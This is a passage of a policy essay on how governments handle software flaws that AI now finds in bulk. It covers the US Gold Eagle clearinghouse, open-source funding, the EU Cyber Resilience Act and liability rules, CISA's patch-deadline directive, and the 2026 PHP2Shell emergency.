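The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in mid-July 2026 to organise vulnerability reports centrally. Executive Order 14409, which also created the voluntary review of AI models, had ordered it. The Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Treasury may have been given this role because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

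Companies, researchers and agencies voluntarily report flaws, mostly ones that AI has found, through VINCE, an existing online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software then sorts the reports, removes duplicates and tries to establish which flaws are real. Reports that pass go to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who have spent decades connecting people who find flaws with people who can fix them. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, a report that meets the requirements opens a case in VINCE.

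Gold Eagle is meant to warn the maker or maintainer privately, with advice on which flaws to fix first, and later to notify operators about the patch. If a researcher's AI model found the flaw in Unpacker, Gold Eagle might merge that report with four others about the same flaw and send the volunteer one message instead of five. It might also tell the company behind the appointment system that its product is affected, but it can't force the company or the volunteer to act.

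The government has put little visible money into finding and fixing flaws. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle used "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests it had no new budget. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on flaw reporting, told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the coordination center doesn't have funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months.

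Moussouris also pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could steal them all at once. She still saw value in a clearinghouse that checks findings before they reach maintainers, if the government runs it well. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought checking was becoming less of a problem as people learned to use the new models. He thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Alex Stamos saw no need for a new body and wanted the government to restaff CISA.

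The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, criticized the whole idea in June, before the launch. It cited an earlier federal scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and agencies exchange signs of attack such as the addresses of hostile servers. The number of participants fell by 65 percent from its 2020 peak, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. One private platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection. Operators often ignored what they received because it lacked the context they needed to act on it.

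The comparison is loose, because a hostile server's address goes to everyone and is useful to hardly any of them, while a flaw in Unpacker has one obvious recipient who can act on it. Still, the old scheme's decline is a fair warning about voluntary sharing. It shows that companies stop contributing when they get little back, and Gold Eagle could easily decline for the same reason.

The group also calls the order's plans an "unnecessary, centralized gatekeeping regime" that slows the release of useful models. That objection applies to the model review but not to the clearinghouse, which doesn't delay releases. In place of both, the group would give advanced models directly to many defenders, as Project Glasswing did, and let them repair their own systems, since they have the strongest interest in doing so. This suits a large company that owns its code. It helps volunteers less, and Torvalds's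 mailing list shows what happens when many well-equipped searchers examine the same open-source code without coordinating. Gold Eagle may not prevent that either, because researchers worldwide can still report directly to the maintainers.

There is little evidence to settle the argument. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how companies could take part, how it would protect what they submitted or how it would set priorities. CISA published a short fact sheet in August. A 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September, which gave companies' lawyers another reason for caution. CISA also lost its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

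The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising reports, but it gave no numbers, and none appear to have come out since. Moussouris had asked the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Simple figures would be useful, such as how many reports led to a released patch and how many days that took compared with reports sent directly to the software's maker.

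### Whether funded projects are more secure

The same lack of measurement affects grants. In *O$$ security*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, Messieh (2024) looked for a correlation between the funding of open-source projects and their security practices. Messieh examined many projects together instead of following a few closely, and calls the study a proof of concept.

A correlation between funding and security practices, whether positive or negative, is weak evidence for or against more spending. Donors tend to choose projects that are already popular and well run, so funded projects could have better practices even if the money changed nothing. A funder might instead pick the projects in the worst shape, as a public agency sometimes should, and its money would then look useless even if it helped. Practices are also only an indirect measure of security. A project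 can require a second person to review every change and still release a serious flaw, as has happened with Firefox.

A government could learn more about the effects of its funding at little extra cost by awarding some grants by lottery. Agencies usually get more good applications than they can pay for. An agency could draw lots among the applicants that barely qualified, then compare winners and losers a year later by running the same AI search for flaws on both and timing how quickly each released patches. No public funder seems to have tried this, though AI has made it much easier than it was in 2024 because one model can now examine hundreds of projects in the same way.

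### Who should pay, and for how long

Some people object to public funding because the heaviest users of open-source software are rich companies. If taxpayers pay for Unpacker's upkeep, the company that built it into a product has even less reason to pay. Two days after PHP's emergency fixes, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued for more funding in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026). He says that systems on which much of the web depends rely on a few volunteers working in their free time. He wants such projects to have more money and more people, and says corporations should contribute both.

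OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others have pledged money to two open-source security programmes at the Linux Foundation, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*. In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell with $5 billion, far more than Germany has spent. But a Red Hat engineer described Lightwell's mission as meeting the needs of Red Hat's business customers. Private money will tend to go to the software that paying customers run, so a small project like Unpacker can miss out even when the total is large.

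Public money does the most good where companies have the weakest reason to pay. A funder could reduce the risk of replacing private money by asking large users to match its grants, but matching works poorly for projects without wealthy backers, which need help most. A levy on software makers would be fairer, but it would require a law, and every maker would argue about its share while the flaws remained unfixed. It therefore seems acceptable for public money to cover some costs that others ought to pay in order to get the flaws fixed.

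Short grants also create problems when they end. A project that hires an engineer for a year has to let that engineer go when the money runs out, even though vulnerability reports will keep arriving. An abandoned improvement can make matters worse if nobody left understands the new code. The near-collapse of the CVE contract shows that permanent services face the same danger when their funding depends on a yearly political decision. Longer contracts are the obvious remedy. A five-year commitment to a few dozen essential projects would probably achieve more than one-year grants to several hundred, although it would leave more projects with nothing and make a bad choice expensive.

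Of the things public funding can provide, people whom a project can trust take the longest. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years helping the tool's tired volunteer maintainer and gradually earning the right to approve changes. A government that paid strangers to join hundreds of small projects at once would give attackers many chances to do the same, and careful maintainers would be right to turn most of the newcomers away.

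Funders can avoid much of this problem by paying for more time from people who already have that trust. Many maintainers have day jobs, and a salary would let some of them leave those jobs. For those who would rather keep them, a funder can fund others to do the work that needs less trust, such as discarding false reports, reproducing real flaws and drafting patches. The seven researchers in the GitHub pilot did this work without being able to change the projects' code. Unpacker's maintainer would still make the final decision, but with this help he could do it in an evening.

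## Duties on software makers to repair flaws

After the volunteer publishes a patch for Unpacker, the company that sells the appointment system still has to build it into an update and send that update to the hospital. This took 25 days in the example, and in most countries no law would have punished the company for taking a year. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes repair a condition of selling software in the EU. A separate directive on product liability will let some victims sue a maker that never sends the update.

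### The repair duties in the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. Foreign makers must comply if they sell in the EU. Cars, aircraft and medical devices are exempt because they have their own safety rules. The law also mostly excludes services that customers reach only through a browser. The CRA therefore covers the appointment system if the hospital runs it on its own computers, but probably not if the company runs it and the hospital logs in through a browser.

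The company would learn from the component list required by the CRA that it has to repair Unpacker. It must also publish an address for reporting flaws and have a coordinated disclosure policy. Under such a policy, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch before describing the flaw publicly.

If the company itself discovers the flaw in Unpacker, it must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. This could reduce how often companies wait for each other to pay for repairs. But hundreds of companies may run the same AI search and send the volunteer maintainer the same report.

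The maker's central duty is to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay". Security updates must be free, unless the maker and a business customer have agreed otherwise for a custom-made product. Where technically feasible, the maker must send them separately from new features, so that a hospital can test a small repair without also testing a redesigned booking screen. Where automatic installation suits the product, as with a baby monitor, it must be on by default, which nearly removes the wait for the owner to act.

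The CRA sets no number of days for "without delay". The right speed depends on the risk, so a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over the hospital's server needs a faster repair than one an attacker can exploit only from inside the building. This is sensible, but nobody can yet say whether the company's 25 days would be legal.

After releasing an update, the maker must publish a description of the flaw and its severity. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. Waiting probably protects users less than it used to, because AI models can now work out some flaws from the fix itself, as the October experiment with Firefox showed.

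The maker must do all this for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If hospitals normally keep an appointment system for ten years, the period should be about ten. But the maker chooses the period and may consider what competitors offer, so an industry could settle on a short one. If that happens, the European Commission can set a longer minimum for that type of product. Makers must show the support period's end date at the time of purchase, so a hospital's purchasing office can compare products on at least one fact about security.

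The repair duties apply to products that makers put on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products only if the maker substantially modifies them. The duty to report flaws under attack started on 11 September 2026 and covers older products as well. For fifteen months, a company must therefore tell the authorities that attackers are using a flaw in its product, but the CRA doesn't oblige it to fix the flaw. If the maker never substantially modifies an old product, the CRA never requires a fix. This is a serious weakness because much of the software in which AI is now finding flaws is old.

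A maker that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The CRA Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a guide by the consultancy ADVISORI. A company with sales of €10 billion could therefore owe €250 million. National authorities can also order a product off the market.

### Open-source stewards and volunteers

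The CRA has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting in software it helps to develop, but only from 11 December 2027, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Authorities cannot fine stewards.

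The CRA places no duties on Unpacker's maintainer. He isn't a steward, because he is an individual, and he isn't a maker in the legal sense, because he earns nothing from the program. If he doesn't fix the flaw, the company has to repair its own copy of Unpacker or replace it. It seems right to put the duty on the company, since it earns money from his code and can hire someone to fix it.

### The reporting clock

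The reporting period starts when a maker becomes aware that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product. The law requires reliable evidence of an attack, so makers don't have to report the thousands of flaws that AI finds until an attacker exploits them. Suppose that at 10:00 on Tuesday 3 November 2026 the company learns that attackers have broken into a clinic through the Unpacker flaw in its appointment system. It has no temporary workaround to offer, and it releases a patch on Thursday 19 November.

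| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Wednesday 4 November, 10:00 | The fact of the attack, and the EU countries where the company knows the product is available |
| Fuller notice | Friday 6 November, 10:00 | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the company has done, what users can do |
| Final report | Thursday 3 December | How severe the flaw is, anything known about the attackers, details of the patch |

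The final report is due 14 days after the company releases the patch. A company that took six months to write a patch could file this report more than six months after the attack and still be on time. The deadlines require a maker to report a problem quickly, but only the separate duty to repair "without delay" requires it to fix the problem, and that duty has not yet taken effect.

The company must also warn affected users. If it fails to warn them in time, the authorities can. These warnings are probably the most useful part of the system for the hospital, because it can disconnect its copy of the software while it waits for the patch.

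Makers file their reports on a website that ENISA runs. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national CSIRT, a government-designated team that responds to computer security incidents. This is normally the team in the country where the maker takes its security decisions. It passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available, and gives market regulators the information they need. ADVISORI notes that staff have to forward reports by hand. Markovic (2026) adds in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that makers have to type their reports into a web form, and may have to file again if they pick the wrong country.

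In exceptional cases the national team may delay forwarding a report, for example while the maker and the finder are working on a patch. The team must tell ENISA at once, give its reasons and say when it will share the report. It can also withhold a report from one country's team, under rules set out in Springlex's *Article 4 Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026). In rarer cases a maker can temporarily withhold most of the details even from ENISA, for instance if sharing them would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then gets a general description and can recommend wider sharing if it sees a danger to the whole EU market.

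Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of reports received since September, although the reporting platform could presumably produce that count every week. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028, when the Commission must also assess how well the platform works.

### Liability as a second route

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets some victims claim compensation from makers, which fines don't provide. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless.

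Proving a defect in somebody else's software is hard, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the CRA's repair duties would probably trigger this second presumption once those duties apply.

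A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe and the update was within its control. Suppose attackers lock the appointment system on day 40 of the Unpacker example, and a patient's illness gets worse because the hospital has to cancel a scan. The volunteer had published his patch on day 20, but the company hadn't yet passed it on. The patient could argue that the missing update made the product defective, and the attackers' part in the harm would not reduce what the company owed. The claim would be much weaker if the attack happened on day 60, because by then the company had released the update and the hospital hadn't installed it. In either case, the patient would have to show that an earlier scan would have prevented the harm.

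Makers can't exclude this liability by contract, as they do for many other losses. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The hospital couldn't recover its lost income, and Jaguar Land Rover couldn't recover the cost of its stopped production line. Because businesses bear much of the cost of cyberattacks, the directive gives makers of business software only a weak reason to patch faster. It matters more for makers of products such as home heating controls, where an attack could damage a house or hurt someone.

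The directive also excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time, although countries may drop this defence. Cheap AI searches for flaws should make the defence harder to use. Volunteers who give software away outside any business are exempt, so a claimant would have to sue the company that built Unpacker into its product.

The United States has no general equivalent of either law. Software licences there usually disclaim responsibility, and courts are reluctant to let customers recover purely financial losses outside their contract. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies liable for insecure software, with protection for those that followed recognised secure practices, but Congress never passed such a law. There are narrower rules, such as a requirement since 2023 that makers of new connected medical devices give the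 Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and patching flaws.

Large American customers can still sue. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike after a faulty update crashed Delta's computers in July 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence go ahead. The case also points to a difficulty with any repair duty, since a maker that rushes out a patch to avoid one lawsuit may face another if the patch breaks its customers' systems.

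### Whether pressure speeds up patches

It is too early to measure the effect of the CRA's repair duties, so the best available evidence concerns a different kind of pressure, publishing a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined how publication changed the time makers took to release patches. It used data from the CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts now handle Gold Eagle's reports, and from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws.

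The study used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to estimate the daily chance that a maker will release a patch for a flaw it knows about but hasn't yet fixed, and how that chance changes once the flaw is public. Making a flaw public multiplied the chance by nearly two and a half. In a hypothetical example, a maker with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, while a 2.5 percent chance would shorten the average to 40 days. The study also found that makers patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software.

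This effect is large but uncertain. The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that Arora and colleagues had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the simple curves seemed to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up patches. The two results may be compatible. If researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, and makers fix the worst flaws first, then privately reported flaws will get quick patches even if publicity helps. Unlike a simple curve, a statistical model can adjust for severity. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the estimated size of the effect depends on how well the model accounted for other factors that affected patching speed.

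Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applies similar pressure by normally giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. It reported in 2022 that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. The figures have no comparison group, and most of the makers were large companies that might have sped up without the deadline.

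*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a theoretical reason to expect deadlines to work. It models a public body that decides how long a maker gets before a flaw becomes public, and a maker that decides when to release its patch. In the model, the maker typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, because its customers bear many of the losses. A shorter deadline leads the maker to release the patch sooner, and a longer one doesn't always produce a better patch.

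There is less evidence on legal pressure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that makers were quicker to patch flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that mainly let them take a system offline. They linked faster patching to pressure from legislation. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that customers complained more about stolen data.

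The CRA relies on a different mechanism from the one Arora and colleagues measured. Makers send their reports to officials in confidence and have to publish a flaw only after fixing it. Warnings to users will create some publicity when attacks are under way. For other flaws, the pressure has to come from regulators willing to decide that a maker took too long, or from researchers who set their own deadlines.

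### A target for thieves, a burden on small makers

Like Gold Eagle, the CRA's reporting system creates a store of reports on unfixed flaws, because makers often have to report before a patch exists. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) calls this store "an extraordinary target". More than fifty security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that governments could also misuse the reports for spying.

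The store is less valuable to a thief than it sounds, because each exploited flaw in it is already known to at least one attacker, and a maker doesn't have to include a working exploit. A thief would probably gain more from Gold Eagle, which collects flaws that may not have been used yet. Even so, a flaw that only one spy agency knows does far more damage once every criminal gang has it. AI also makes a vague report more dangerous, since an attacker who learns roughly what kind of flaw a product contains can have a model search for it. The power to delay sharing is therefore useful, although every delay leaves defenders in some countries without a warning.

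Companies also complain about the paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, objects that EU laws set different reporting deadlines, so companies file premature updates when they should be fixing incidents. It calls for one form for all the laws and a main deadline of 72 hours that starts only when the company has confirmed an incident. The single form is a good idea, particularly for small companies where the same people write the patches and the reports. The later deadline is harder to justify, because the first warning requires very little information and attackers can do a lot in two days.

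Small makers may also decide that selling in the EU is no longer worth the trouble. When the Commission proposed the CRA in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion in a market with a turnover of about €1.5 trillion, or roughly 2 percent. Relative to their size, small firms bear a heavier burden, because a company with ten employees needs a disclosure policy and a component list just as a company with ten thousand does. The law gives them a little relief; for example, authorities can't fine the smallest makers for missing the 24-hour deadline.

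If a maker leaves the market because it can't afford to repair its product, future customers may be better off buying from someone else, but existing customers are worse off, especially if nobody else makes software for their equipment. Any estimate of how many makers will leave is a guess until the repair duties begin.

Repair duties don't help once the maker has gone out of business. A company that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users, but the CRA doesn't require it to arrange for anyone else to take over repairs. A fine has no effect on a bankrupt company. The liability directive helps victims somewhat. They can sue the importer if the maker is outside the EU, and governments may set up compensation funds for those with nobody left to sue, but neither measure gets the flaw repaired.

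A government could require software makers to deposit their source code with a third party, which would release it to customers if the maker closed. Some large buyers already require this in their contracts. The code used to be of limited value to customers because few could repair software they hadn't written, but AI models that can find a flaw and draft a fix may make it much more useful. Without the code, a hospital that found a serious flaw in an appointment system whose maker had closed would have to take the system offline or replace it.

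## Duties on operators to install patches

In the Unpacker example, the hospital took 35 days to install the company's update, and no fixed deadline applied. The US government sets deadlines for installing updates only for its own civilian agencies. It does so through binding operational directives, which are compulsory cyber security instructions that the agency CISA issues for the Department of Homeland Security. The directives don't cover national security systems or certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

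CISA issued the current rule, *BOD 26-04* (2026), on 10 June, eight days after President Trump's executive order on AI. CISA cites the speed of AI-assisted attacks as one reason to patch quickly.

### Four questions and a deadline

Under Directive 26-04, an agency works out its deadline for each flaw on each system from four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
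- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, so the agency has to answer only the first one itself. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines for all sixteen combinations, which fit into a small table:

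| | Automated, total control | Automated, partial control | Not automated, total control | Not automated, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue, exposed | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
| In the catalogue, not exposed | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
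| Not in the catalogue, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Any three "yes" answers lead to the three-day deadline, and a flaw in the catalogue never gets more than 14 days.

Suppose the hospital in the example belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency that has to follow the directive. Its appointment system is on the internet and lets patients upload archives without logging in. A script could find such systems, upload a hostile archive and take over the server through the Unpacker flaw. Nobody has exploited the flaw yet, so it isn't in the catalogue, but the answers to the other three questions are "yes", so the hospital has three days to install the patch.

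The hospital could take the system off the internet, which would extend the deadline to 60 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that deadlines change when the facts do. If attackers then used the flaw and CISA listed it, the deadline would return to three days, even with the system offline, and the hospital would also have to check for intruders.

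The hospital's laptops have a document reader with a flaw that criminals already exploit. The attack gives them total control, but it works only if an employee opens a hostile file, and the laptops can't be reached from the internet. If CISA decides that attackers can't reliably automate the attack, the hospital has 14 days to install the patch. A third flaw, in the program that runs the laboratory's label printers, lets someone inside the network see part of the print queue after some tricky manual work. The answer to all four questions is "no" for this flaw, so the patch can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, which may be years away.

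AI could shorten many of these deadlines without any change to the directive. If models get good enough at writing convincing emails and choosing recipients, CISA might have to count the attack on the document reader as automated, which would cut the deadline from 14 days to three.

### How much work is urgent

CISA presents the directive as a way to "patch smarter, not harder", because agencies can put off most patches and concentrate on a few. Its main evidence is an estimate that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave reporters on the day of the announcement. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Butera said that 1 percent of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day tier, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. The Record also attributes the figures to a single agency. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding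 Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* applies them to federal agencies in general, which goes further than the evidence. CISA doesn't appear to have published the analysis or named the agency.

Even if the estimate is typical, 1 percent can be a lot of work. An agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have to fix 1,000 of them within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

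Putting off the other patches is also risky. CISA's previous directive, *BOD 22-01*, warned that some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws, including ones rated medium or low. An attacker who gets in through one flaw may gain more control through others that can't be reached from the internet. AI models are getting good at such multi-step attacks, as the British tests on simulated networks showed. CISA is betting that patching the entry points quickly is worth leaving more of these internal flaws open, which seems reasonable when staff are scarce.

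### The earlier rules and their results

Directive 26-04 replaces two older directives. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix flaws one severity level lower. The second, Directive 22-01, created the KEV catalogue in 2021 and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021.

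CISA created the catalogue because severity scores measure how bad an attack could be, but not whether anyone is carrying it out. It found that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of known flaws. Of those, they used 42 percent on the day the flaw became public, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. Even a three-day deadline would have come too late to stop the first attacks through half of these flaws, though it could still protect the many operators whom attackers don't reach on the first day.

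A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch, to enter the catalogue. In *KEVology*, Beardsley complains that people often treat the list as a simple set of compliance tasks, which it was never meant to be.

Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning their systems from the outside, published the largest study of the earlier rule, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). The company examined 1.4 million organisations and found a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Federal agencies with a duty to patch were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines.

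Neither comparison isolates the mandate's effect. Listed flaws would be fixed faster even without a law, because attackers are using them, the press writes about them, and CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists, whereas some unlisted flaws have no patch. Most of the 1.4 million organisations also had no legal duty to follow the catalogue. The gap between 174 and 621 days therefore mostly reflects how operators respond to danger and publicity, perhaps including publicity from the list itself.

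The comparison between agencies and other organisations is more relevant, but agencies differ from a typical company in more than their legal duties. CISA scans their networks, sends them reports and gives them shared tools. They may also have patched faster before 2021. A better study would measure how quickly agencies and similar organisations outside the directive, such as state governments, patched the same flaw before and after CISA listed it. If agencies sped up more, the duty would probably be the reason.

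In the blog post announcing Directive 26-04, Butera and a colleague cited Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly survey of security incidents. The report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days. Since most of the flaws were not fully fixed, the median presumably covers only those that were, and so understates how long operators take.

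The 43 days can't be compared with Bitsight's 174 to show progress, because the two studies measured different organisations in different ways. The fall from 38 to 26 percent does mean that in 2025, before the surge in AI discoveries, operators were already falling behind on the small share of flaws that mattered most. This may be because they had more listed flaws to fix, rather than because they became lazier.

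### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, operators worldwide had to urgently patch PHP, which some 70 percent of websites use. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several flaws in it in 2024 that looked worrying but that nobody could exploit, so they went unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the small team of maintainers had known of the problem. In 2026, the security group Calif used AI to help turn such flaws into working exploits, and told the foundation that looks after PHP.

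The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a web developer's account of the week, explains how they worked. If a request makes PHP run out of its permitted memory at the wrong moment, PHP can keep half-finished data and use it later. An attacker who controls that data can take over the program. On one common type of server, this could happen with the default settings and before any of the website's own code ran, so writing that code carefully gave no protection.

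The foundation had planned to announce the flaws and the patches together. But on 20 October someone posted about the flaws on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the PHP team rushed out the patches the next day. In the meantime the official advice was to take websites down. Dozens of governments and businesses did so, as Greig reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026).

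Something other than the leak may have alerted the first attackers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the post. On 21 October, CISA told everyone to patch immediately, though it had seen no attacks by then, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026).

CISA added both flaws to the catalogue on the evening of Monday 26 October and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday. It would not describe the attacks. According to Greig, a spokesperson pointed to a rule under which "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. Companies had seen thousands of failed attempts. Two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had reported successful attacks and then retracted the claims.

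Solid proof of successful attacks through the PHP flaws arrived at about the same time as the order. The AI company Perplexity caught someone using the flaws to run commands on one of its honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins calling this the "highest-quality confirmation" so far. The number of real victims is still unknown. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the extent of successful attacks as unclear, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking.

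The difficulty of building the exploit probably limited attacks more than the fast response did. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 42 million public PHP services, and by 27 October operators had patched a little over 10 million of them. If the rest had been easy to attack, criminals would surely have attacked many more of them. Experts worked out reliable methods only around the weekend of 24 October, and one researcher needed about 19 hours to break into a server that its owner had baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin.

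*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. In hindsight, some organisations that took their sites down probably didn't need to, but they couldn't have known that on 20 October, when the flaws were public and no patch existed. Still, operators who shut down unnecessarily in October may hesitate next time.

The episode was an incomplete test of the new directive, because agencies don't have to meet its deadlines until 7 December 2026 and CISA doesn't appear to have published how many patched PHP by the Thursday. The dates still suggest that the directive would require agencies to patch sooner. CISA issued the order five days after the patch, once it had evidence of attempted attacks. Under the new table, a public PHP server would probably get the three-day deadline at once, because it is exposed and an attacker could automate the attack and gain total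 control. If agencies counted from the release of the patch, they would have had to finish by 24 October, two days before CISA listed the flaws.

The history of the flaws suggests a weakness in Directive 26-04. In 2024, people who knew PHP well decided that the flaws weren't urgent because nobody could exploit them, but two years later someone could. The directive asks agencies to make thousands of similar decisions about which patches can wait for the next upgrade. CISA can change its published answers when a better model appears, but an agency has to notice the change and may then have three days to do work it had planned for next year.

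### Where fast deadlines fail

An agency can't patch software it doesn't know it has. During the emergency, Greig reported that nobody outside could tell how many federal systems used PHP. CISA tracks agencies' progress on a central dashboard and scans their networks from outside. But IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says that the dashboard relies on agencies to update it and that many had blocked CISA's scanners. The directive orders agencies to unblock the scanners immediately and gives them 180 days to set up continuous tracking of every system that outsiders can reach.

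A good inventory of installed software saves a lot of time when patching. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, and credits a tool that already listed the PHP version on each server. The post promotes the tool, but the explanation is believable, because a team without such a list would have had to make one first. Tenable, which also sells software for this work, warns that organisations that scan their systems only occasionally will struggle to comply.

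Components inside other products are harder to find and sometimes can't be patched directly. If the catalogue listed Unpacker, the hospital would have to find out that its appointment system contained it and then ask the company for an update. Between day 20 and day 45 there was no update to install. The law firm Wiley Rein objects in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. Under the earlier directive, an agency that couldn't apply the listed remedy in time had to remove the system from its network, and CISA granted no waivers.

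Old software causes the same problem. Millions of websites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them. The PHP team published only minimal fixes for a few unsupported versions and left operators to build those fixes into their own copies. To install a proper update, an owner may first have to rewrite the site to work with a newer version, which nobody can do in three days.

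Patches also break things. CISA removes a flaw from the catalogue if the patch causes an unforeseen problem worse than the flaw, but by then some agency has already installed the patch and suffered the problem. With 14 days to patch, the hospital can test an update on a spare machine and wait for a quiet weekend to install it. With three days, it may have to either shorten the test or go a working day without its booking system. Some operators gain time for testing by using a web application firewall, a filter that blocks hostile requests. The filter can be bypassed, as somebody showed when Cloudflare, which sells one, invited the public to try to get past its PHP rules.

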